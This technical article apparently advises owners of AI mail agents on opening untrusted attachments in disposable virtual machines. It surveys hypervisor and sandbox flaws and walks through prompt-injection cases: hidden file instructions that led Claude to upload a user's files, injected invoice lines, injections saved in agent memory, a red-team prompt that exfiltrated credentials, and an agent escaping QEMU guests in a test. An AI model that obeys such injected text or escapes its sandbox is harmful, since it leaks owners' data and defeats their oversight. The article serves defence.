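Some exposure remains because tasks that people started on their own computers before 6 October stay there, and existing desktop installations on business plans can still run locally. Users also have to accept that Anthropic's servers process any file the agent opens.

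SharedRoot probably wasn't the main reason for the move to the cloud. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported in early July, before the researchers published their attack, that sessions would run in the cloud by default. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic, quoted in Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026), explained that users disliked how much disk space and battery the local virtual machine used and how it slowed their computers, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

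### A copying function that let the model choose the path

Copying single files is safer than sharing a folder only if trusted code controls where each copy goes. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, has a plugin that runs Python code in an isolated cloud sandbox. Helper functions on the host move files in and out. According to Microsoft (2026), developers of the .NET version accidentally marked the function for copying files out as a tool the model could use. The model could then set the path where the file was saved on the host, and no code checked that path.

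A prompt injection could make the model write a malicious program in the sandbox, then have a trusted function on the host save it to a Windows folder whose contents run when the user next signs in. The sandbox itself worked as intended. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) classes this vulnerability as path traversal and rates it 9.9 out of 10. The function for copying files into the sandbox had a similar flaw. It accepted any path on the host, so an injection could make it copy in an SSH key.

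Version 1.71.0 removed the first function from the model's tools. Developers can still call the function from their own code, but it now checks that the path leads to a permitted folder. The equivalent check for uploads is optional. Microsoft advises developers to treat every tool parameter that the model can influence as if the attacker had written it.

A mail agent can avoid this flaw because it doesn't need to choose any file paths. The program that starts the guest can copy the attachment into it as input.bin and save the result under the job's number, such as 4172.txt. The model only has to identify the attachment by its position in a message, such as the third.

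### What the host should accept back

The guest's result comes from a machine that an attacker may control. Suppose the guest's job is to remove the scripts from a PDF and return a clean copy. If the original file hijacked the guest, the returned copy can be a second crafted file, which the host's PDF library then parses on the machine that holds the agent's secrets. In that case the virtual machine has given the owner almost no protection. The guest should instead return data in a format so simple that the host needs almost no parsing code.

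Raw pixels are one such form. The host decides in advance that every page will be 1,240 by 1,754 pixels, which is A4 at 150 dots per inch, with three bytes for the colour of each pixel. Every page is then exactly this long:

1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes

The host accepts a page only if it has this length. Any bytes of the right length make a valid picture, so an attacker can send a misleading picture but not a malformed one. If the guest chose the width and height, the host would multiply two untrusted numbers, and the same kind of multiplication made the image decoder's counter wrap around. A 200-page contract takes 1.3 GB in this form, so the host should handle one page at a time.

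The host can compress these pixels into a PNG and show it to the model, since writing a PNG doesn't involve parsing one. But text recognition should run in a guest, because it uses complicated software to read the attacker's pixels. Giving the model pictures costs far more than giving it text.

Plain text will therefore suit most agents. The host stops reading at a fixed length and checks that the bytes are valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. It should also remove control characters, which can change what a terminal displays, and invisible characters, which a model may read but a person can't see. The text is then safe to store, but another program may still interpret it. A line that starts with an equals sign can become a formula if the agent pastes it into a spreadsheet, and a quotation mark can end an argument in a shell command, as it did in Barracuda's gateway.

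The narrowest form is a short list of fields, known as a schema. For invoices, it might look like this:

| Field | What the host accepts |
|---|---|
| Invoice number | Up to 20 letters and digits |
| Date | A real date in the past two years |
| Amount | A whole number of cents, up to 5,000,000 |
| Currency | EUR, GBP or USD |
| Bank account | Up to 34 letters and digits, with correct check digits |

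The host rejects any result with a missing, extra or invalid field. None of these fields has room for a paragraph of instructions, but a 500-character "notes" field would have. Some legitimate documents will also fail these checks, such as a credit note with a negative amount, and a person has to handle those.

Simple rules can fill in the fields if a supplier always uses the same layout. For other invoices, a model usually has to read the text, including any instructions the attacker put there. This model should have no tools and no access to other mail, and the host should check its answer in the same way. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, in which one agent reads untrusted content and returns structured facts to the main agent. The company warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts those facts more than raw text because they came from its own system.

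### Dangerzone

Dangerzone, a free program for journalists, has long used pixels in this way. Micah Lee, a journalist and security engineer, developed it, and the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation now maintains it. It accepts more than 20 file types, including PDFs, office documents and common image formats.

Inside a sandbox with no network access, Dangerzone converts a suspicious document to a PDF, if it isn't one already, and turns each page into a list of red, green and blue values. A separate step builds a new PDF from these values on the user's computer. An attacker who hijacks the sandbox can change the page images, but the host never has to open a PDF that the sandbox wrote. The new PDF omits the original's macros and scripts, as well as its metadata, which could identify a journalist's source.

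The Freedom of the Press Foundation's documentation explains that Dangerzone took its idea from a similar tool in Qubes OS but uses containers instead of virtual machines. This exposed a shared kernel to hostile documents until version 0.7.0 added gVisor. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) announced the change on behalf of the Dangerzone and gVisor projects.

Include Security (2024) conducted a 12-day audit of Dangerzone for the Open Technology Fund in December 2023. The Freedom of the Press Foundation called the result favourable. But the audit came nine months before Dangerzone's use of gVisor was announced, so it is better evidence for the basic design than for the isolation Dangerzone uses today.

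The safe copy is less useful than the original. A spreadsheet becomes pictures of its pages, without formulas, and nobody can select or search the text unless text recognition software processes the pictures. That software can mistake a 3 for an 8, which matters in an account number, although the check digits should catch a single wrong digit. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone for Journalists* points out that Dangerzone also can't tell the user whether the original was malicious, so it gives no warning about the sender.

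An agent can read an invoice directly from the text or pixels and skip the last step, building the new PDF. It needs that PDF only when it forwards the document to a colleague.

### Instructions that survive isolation

The guest does not filter out text that instructs the model. Suppose an invoice contains a line asking the reader to send copies of the last ten invoices to a new address. The PDF is valid, the parser extracts the line correctly, and the host deletes the guest on time, but the line still ends up in the model's context. Sending the host an image of the page instead of its text would remove white text on a white background, but the model could still read instructions in small grey print.

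A flaw in Cowork shows how little the sandbox matters in such an attack. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork must reach in order to work. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but it did not stop the upload. The company fixed the flaw with a proxy that rejects requests carrying any key other than the user's.

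Injected text can also run as code on the host. Microsoft found a second flaw in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030, in a search function that built a line of Python around a value supplied by the model. In Microsoft's example, a hotel finder, the value was a city name. A crafted value could run any command on the machine, much like the file name in Barracuda's archive. An invoice agent that looks up suppliers by name could have the same flaw, even if it parses every attachment in a perfectly isolated guest.

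Models have become good at ignoring such instructions, but they still sometimes follow them. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt in a test by the security company Gray Swan. When attackers could adapt over 100 attempts, 5 to 6 percent succeeded. An attacker can make that many attempts by emailing a mailbox that accepts messages from strangers. An attacker could also send one message to a thousand companies and, at 0.1 percent, expect it to work at about one of them.

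An injection may also outlast the guest, because many agents keep notes between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in those notes is loaded again each time the agent starts. If a mail agent records that a supplier "prefers payment to the new account", the note remains after the guest is deleted. The agent shouldn't be able to write to its long-term memory while it handles a stranger's mail.

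### False results from a hijacked guest

A hijacked guest can return any result that has the right form. For example, a false account number passes every test in the schema if its check digits are correct.

If the guest held only one file, an attacker who makes it return a false account number gains less than it seems, because the sender could have typed that number into the invoice. The danger is greater when other people rely on the original file. An approver might open the PDF, see the supplier's usual account and approve the payment, while the agent pays the account that the guest returned. The approver should therefore see the values the agent will use. The owner could also parse the file again in a second guest with a different library and compare the results. A mismatch would be a good reason to stop, but a match proves little, since a parser that works correctly would still return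 the false number written in a fraudulent invoice.

The host also shouldn't rely on the guest to establish whether a file can be trusted. If the guest reports that the file has a valid signature or came from a known supplier, the attacker may have written that report. Before the guest starts, the host should record the file's fingerprint and which message it came from, both of which it can determine without the guest. It should run any signature check in a separate guest that hasn't opened the document for another purpose. That guest also has to parse the file, so its result isn't a reason to skip other checks.

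### Limits on what the agent may do

Neither the guest nor the model can guarantee that the text is true, so the owner has to limit what the agent can do after reading it. The agent can compare the account number on an invoice with the company's own supplier records and pay only if they match. When a supplier's account number changes, a person should confirm the change by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file, because the attacker may have put a false one in the invoice.

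An agent that handles mail needs limits on both reading and sending. Restricting its replies to the original sender doesn't prevent a leak if that sender is the attacker. While the agent works on a stranger's invoice, it is safer to give it only the current message and the matching supplier record. An injection then can't make it reveal old correspondence, because it can't search the mailbox. The agent can still draft a reply, and ordinary code can set the recipient and refuse attachments from elsewhere.

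Credentials should also stay with a program outside the agent. Anthropic says that in Cowork's cloud sessions, the tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox, and the server calls those services instead. As with Ghosh's proxy, this prevents an attacker from stealing a token but not from misusing it through the agent, so the token's rights need to be narrow too. For example, if a token only allows the agent to create drafts, the agent can't use it to send anything, whatever the model has read.

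Owners often ask a person to approve each action, but this works poorly when the agent asks too often. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 percent of its requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many bad actions people let through. But an accounts clerk who has to confirm every saved invoice will probably stop reading the prompts. The clerk is more likely to read a prompt carefully if it appears only when a supplier's bank details change.

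Anthropic also tested what happens when a malicious instruction comes from a trusted user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A mail agent faces a similar risk when an employee forwards a stranger's message and adds "please take care of this". Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on which files the agent could read would have stopped the attack, because the prompt came from a trusted user.

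The evidence that such limits hold is weaker than the evidence on prompt injection. Anthropic gives success rates for attacks on its models, but for its access limits it mostly describes individual incidents in its own products. In those incidents, well-tested components such as hypervisors and gVisor held, while the software Anthropic had built around them failed. SharedRoot followed the same pattern two months later, when a mount Anthropic had set up exposed the Mac's files. An owner should expect the weakest point to be their own code for copying files and carrying out the agent's requests, and should keep that code short enough to review line by line.

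## How the virtual machine boundary fails

Hypervisors have flaws too, though the code around them usually fails first. An attacker who controls a guest can exploit the program that emulates its devices, exploit the part of the hypervisor inside the host's kernel, or read the host's secrets through the processor that the guest and host share. Each method has had at least one serious case since the start of 2025.

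### Emulated devices

On 4 March, Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) announced fixes for three flaws in its VMware hypervisors. Broadcom had information that attackers were already using all three. The most serious, CVE-2025-22224, scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and was in VMCI, a channel through which a guest and its host exchange data.

Broadcom describes the error as a gap between checking a value and using it. A guest and the program that emulates its devices can often access the same memory. Suppose the program reads a length of 100 bytes there, accepts it, and reads the length again when it copies the data. If the guest changes the number to 10,000 in between, the program writes far past the end of its buffer.

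An attacker with administrator rights in the guest could use the flaw to run code in the VMX process, the program on the host that runs that guest. VMware keeps this process in a sandbox, much as Firecracker's jailer does, so the attacker didn't yet control the host. CVE-2025-22225 then let code in the VMX process write to the host's kernel. CVE-2025-22226 leaked the process's memory, which could presumably help the attacker find the right addresses. This last flaw was in VMware's code for shared folders, so sharing folders with a guest can expose the hypervisor as well as the files.

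Broadcom offered no workaround, and CERT-EU's *Several Vulnerabilities in VMware Products* (2025) recommended updating as soon as possible. But Security Affairs' *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware attacks* shows that criminals were still finding unpatched machines in early 2026, almost a year after the fix.

Firecracker has a much better record. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counts two published flaws in the two years to May 2026, the memory error in Firecracker's PCI support and the file-overwriting flaw in its jailer. The paper classes both as escapes, but neither is much of a threat to a well-configured parser guest. PCI support is off by default, and AWS says that running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or certain snapshot settings. The jailer flaw requires access to the jailer's folder on the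 host, which a guest doesn't have. AWS advises owners to restrict that folder to trusted users.

Even a guest with few devices usually needs a disk. In May 2026 the developers of Cloud Hypervisor, which resembles Firecracker and is also written in Rust, fixed a memory error in its disk code, CVE-2026-45782. The flaw affected the default settings, and the developers warned that an attacker could use it to escape the virtual machine completely. They had written a fuzzer for the disk code, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov discovered that the project's automatic checks compiled the fuzzer without running it. A member of the Qubes OS security team found the flaw in a manual audit.

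### KVM and nested virtualization

Firecracker, QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor can all run on KVM, the hypervisor code inside the Linux kernel. Wilhelm (2021) of Project Zero pointed out that an attacker can exploit a flaw in KVM whichever program emulates the devices. Such a flaw can also let the attacker run code directly in the host's kernel, where Firecracker's jailer has no effect.

One such flaw, CVE-2026-53359 or "Januscape", became public on 6 July 2026. It had been in KVM since 2010 and affected Intel and AMD processors. Google paid a $250,000 reward for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).

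Januscape is in KVM's code for shadow page tables. Older processors couldn't translate a guest's memory addresses in two steps, as current ones do, so KVM combined the guest's tables and the hypervisor's into a single "shadow" table and updated it whenever the guest changed its tables. KVM still needs this code when a guest runs guests of its own, because nesting adds a third translation step and the processor can do only two.

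To save work, KVM reuses parts of the shadow table. It looked for a part with the right page number but didn't check that the part was the right kind. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* explains that a one-line fix adds this check. Without the check, the kernel could go on using memory it had already released. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that a guest could use this flaw to crash the host or escape to it.

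The attack requires root in the guest and works only if the host allows nested virtualization. A parser guest does not need to run other guests, so the owner can turn the feature off. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) explains how to do this on Ubuntu. Turning it off also blocks Zapscape, another flaw in the shadow code, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in August. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim showed that an attacker could use Zapscape to run commands on the host as root. Owners who turned nesting off in July were already protected when Zapscape was disclosed.

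The owner of a rented cloud server has less control. To run Firecracker there, they usually need the provider to allow nested virtualization, and other customers on the same physical host may be allowed to use it too. Arnold warns that if the provider's hypervisor is based on KVM, one of those customers might use Januscape to compromise the host. Only the provider can install the fix, but the owner can still turn off nesting inside the rented server so that the parser's guest can't use it.

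### Secrets that leak through the processor

An attacker may be able to learn something from the host without breaking out of the guest, by using a Spectre attack. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will run next and runs them early. It bases these predictions on past behavior, recorded in a component called the branch predictor. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data those instructions touched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can then work out what that data was by timing later operations.

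VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, is a Spectre attack by a guest virtual machine on its host. Code in the guest trains the branch predictor so that the processor mispredicts a branch in a host program and accesses secret data. The researchers found that on all AMD Zen processors, including the latest generation, the predictor "cannot distinguish between host and guest execution" (quoted in Openwall, 2025). Older Intel processors are also vulnerable, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*.

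Linux already protected KVM from such attacks, but not the program that emulates the guest's devices. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* explains that the fix clears the branch predictor after a guest stops running and before that program resumes. This slows down guests that use their devices constantly, but it should barely affect one that reads a single invoice and returns a page of text.

SecurityWeek's *VMScape* describes an exploit that could leak arbitrary memory at 32 bytes per second and took about 18 minutes to extract a disk encryption key. In a guest with a 30-second limit, it could read at most 960 bytes. A password is shorter than that, but the attacker has to find it first, so the time limit is a good defence against this particular attack.

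Other leaks may be much faster. VUSec's *Training Solo* reports attacks that read kernel memory on recent Intel processors at up to 17 kilobytes per second. Those attacks didn't cross from a guest to its host, but the researchers also found two hardware flaws that make guest-to-host attacks possible again. A small hypervisor such as Firecracker doesn't solve the problem either, since Weissman and colleagues demonstrated Spectre attacks on it.

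An attacker who has read a secret still has to get it out of a guest that has no network. The secret can leave only in the result that the guest returns, and it reaches the attacker only if the agent quotes that result in a reply. Limiting the result to a few checked fields makes this harder, but a 20-character invoice number could still carry half of a 40-character key. The surest protection is to run the parser on a physical machine that holds no secrets.

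### Five sandbox products and their updates

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products that developers use to run untrusted code from AI agents. They measured how much of the host the code can attack, what it can learn about the host, how many extra Linux protections an owner can add, how many flaws the isolation software has had, how quickly each product adopts fixes, and how much public fuzzing the software gets. They gave no overall ranking, because owners have different priorities. The table gives some of the results.

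| Product | Isolation | Host details revealed, out of 28 | Published flaws in two years | State of updates in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 0 | 2 | Self-hosted version lacked a fix for 44 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 0 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 | 2 | Same hypervisor version for 471 days |
| gVisor | Kernel in user space | 2 | 3 | Current |
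| daytona | Container (runc) | 10 | 4 | Current |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that microVMs, gVisor and containers fall into clearly distinct groups on every measure of design. In support of this, code in daytona's container could read the serial numbers of the host's disks, while code in the e2b and microsandbox guests could read nothing about the host. All four flaws in runc, the program that starts daytona's containers, allowed some form of escape, while none of gVisor's three did. Daytona also blocks an owner from adding five of seven common Linux protections without changing its source code, while the microVM products block none of them.

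The separation is less clear for the features an attacker can reach. Of 14 features that past attacks have used, code in gVisor could reach 5, in e2b 7, in microsandbox and daytona 11 each, and in arrakis 12. Many of the features arrakis exposes belong to the guest's own kernel, whereas those exposed by daytona, a container, belong to the host's, so arrakis isn't necessarily less secure despite its higher total. KVM is a real concern, though, because an ordinary program in an arrakis guest could open it and probably use it to start guests of its own. An attacker needs this nested virtualization for Januscape, which became public about six weeks after the study's date.

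The zero for libkrun is weak evidence that it is secure. It has no public fuzzer, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it, so perhaps nobody has looked hard for flaws. Firecracker has no public fuzzer either, although AWS may well run one internally. gVisor has the most thorough public testing of the five.

The time products took to adopt a fix varied most. The developers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor published each fix on the same day as the flaw, and gVisor's users often had a fix months before the flaw became public. But arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor since 4 February 2025, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers released 12 newer ones. That version was 471 days old, but the oldest security fix it lacked had come out only about 90 days earlier, and the fix for the disk flaw only a week earlier.

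The self-hosted version of e2b lacked the fix for Firecracker's PCI flaw, though the flaw matters only if PCI support is on. Customers of e2b's cloud service couldn't check whether they had the fix, because the company doesn't publish which version it runs. Strong isolation evidently doesn't guarantee prompt updates, since arrakis was far behind while daytona was current.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested only default settings on a single server, didn't try to break out of any product, and excluded leaks through the processor. The products may also have changed since May. But an owner can easily check the delay by comparing the hypervisor version that a product installs with the newest one from the hypervisor's developers.

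Fixes for the host's kernel also take time to reach users. Linux developers released corrected kernels for Januscape on 4 July, two days before the details became public. On 11 July Arnold listed the fix as still pending for all seven Ubuntu releases, and Cozystack told users of Talos Linux that no corrected version existed. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks at the time, although anyone could download a program that demonstrated the flaw. That week, even a diligent owner could do little except turn off nesting.

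### What an attachment would have to do

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test in which an AI agent escaped from an ordinary QEMU/KVM guest three times. The agent didn't escape from Firecracker, but it did crash the host.

An attacker who can only send an attachment has a harder task, because they first need a parser flaw to run any code in the guest. Most of the escapes described here, including Januscape, Zapscape, CVE-2025-22224 and Firecracker's PCI flaw, then require root. If the parser runs under an ordinary account, the attacker must gain root before attacking the hypervisor, which takes a flaw in the guest's kernel such as Copy Fail or one of the related flaws that AWS (2026) listed in May.

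Some sandboxes run everything in the guest as root, so an attacker who takes over the parser doesn't need a separate exploit to gain root there. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that arrakis and microsandbox do this by default. This default helps the attacker even though the machine will soon be deleted. The owner can fix it by giving the parser an ordinary account in the guest image.

The attack also has to finish before the host's timer runs out. Without a network, the attacker can't watch it, correct a mistake or download more code, so the file has to contain everything the attack needs. The attacker may not know which processor or kernel the host has, and the e2b result suggests that a Firecracker guest reveals little about either. Hypervisor exploits often depend on such details. A wrong guess will probably cause a crash, and the next file opens in a fresh guest.

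However, the timer limits only the final run. An attacker can install the same open-source hypervisor on their own machine, let an AI agent spend weeks developing an exploit for it, and then put the exploit into a PDF. If the owner rents guests from a sandbox company, the attacker may be able to become a customer and practise on similar hosts. Disposable guests also help the attacker a little, because they start in the same state every time. The attacker can then send thousands of copies at almost no cost, or include exploits for several versions in one file.

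Well-funded groups could probably build an exploit chain that combines a parser flaw with a virtual machine escape, given the complexity of the exploit NSO Group fit into an image. Most criminals would do better to look for agents that open attachments on the machine that holds their secrets, where a parser flaw alone is enough to steal them.

### When the odds multiply

Suppose the parser, the guest's kernel and the hypervisor each lack an important fix on 10 percent of days, and the attacker has an exploit for every missing fix. On a shared host, the attacker succeeds whenever the parser is out of date, which is about 37 days a year. With a disposable guest, all three have to be out of date at once. If the delays are unrelated, the chance on any given day is

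0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. An attacker who sent one file a day would wait almost three years on average. The percentages are only an illustration, but any layer that fails independently of the others reduces the odds in this way.

But an attacker who sends the file to 1,000 such companies can expect to find one of them exposed on any given day.

The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a single script updates all three every night, and it stops working without anyone noticing. The parser, the guest's kernel and the hypervisor then fall behind together. Whenever the parser is out of date, the other two are as well, so the calculation becomes

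0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1

and the guest has added no protection against known flaws. The attacker doesn't have to choose a day at random, either. They can wait until a flaw becomes public and send the file before most owners have the fix.

Layers can share a flaw as well as a delay. The guest and the host usually both run Linux, often from the same distributor. An attacker who takes over the Firecracker process through a device flaw still has to get past the jailer, and might do so with the same kernel flaw that made them root in the guest, if the jailer's filter allows the necessary system calls. One kernel flaw would then defeat two layers that the calculation counts separately.

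An owner can't know the real probabilities, so an exact figure for the combined risk would be misleading. Looking for single mistakes that would weaken several layers at once is more useful. A check that runs on another machine and reports the age of each component would catch one such mistake, the broken script.

### Choices for the owner

The guest needs only a disk for the system, a disk for the attachment and some way to return the result. Everything else should be off, including nested virtualization and Firecracker's PCI support. Unlike a patch, turning off a feature also protects against flaws in it that nobody has found yet.

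Disposable guests make it easier to update the host. An owner may put off restarting a host that runs long-lived virtual machines because people are using them. A parser host can stop accepting files, wait half a minute for the last guest to finish, and restart with a new kernel while another host takes over. Trail of Bits warns that older Linux releases can receive fixes too slowly, so the parser host should run a release that gets kernel updates quickly. If a serious flaw has no fix and the owner can't turn off the affected feature, it may be best to leave strangers' attachments unopened for a few days.

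The parser host should hold no secrets, so the agent should run on another machine. The network should prevent the parser host from opening connections to the agent's machine. An attacker who escapes the virtual machine could then still read other attachments and falsify their results, but couldn't take over the mailbox. Any code the attacker installs on the host survives after the guest is deleted, so the owner should rebuild the host regularly from a clean image, perhaps every night.

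A host crash may be a failed attempt to escape the virtual machine. If the queue resends the same file after a crash, one attachment can bring down every parser host in turn. The queue should therefore run on a separate machine, record which files were open when a host crashed, and set them aside for a person to investigate.

For the highest-value cases, the owner can use a separate physical machine only to open attachments. A newsroom that receives leaked documents or a company whose agent prepares very large payments might do this. Other customers can't attack such a machine from a neighbouring guest, and a processor leak can't expose anyone else's secrets. The files should still open in disposable guests. A separate machine costs more and needs its own maintenance, so for an agent that handles ordinary invoices, an up-to-date host without secrets is probably enough.
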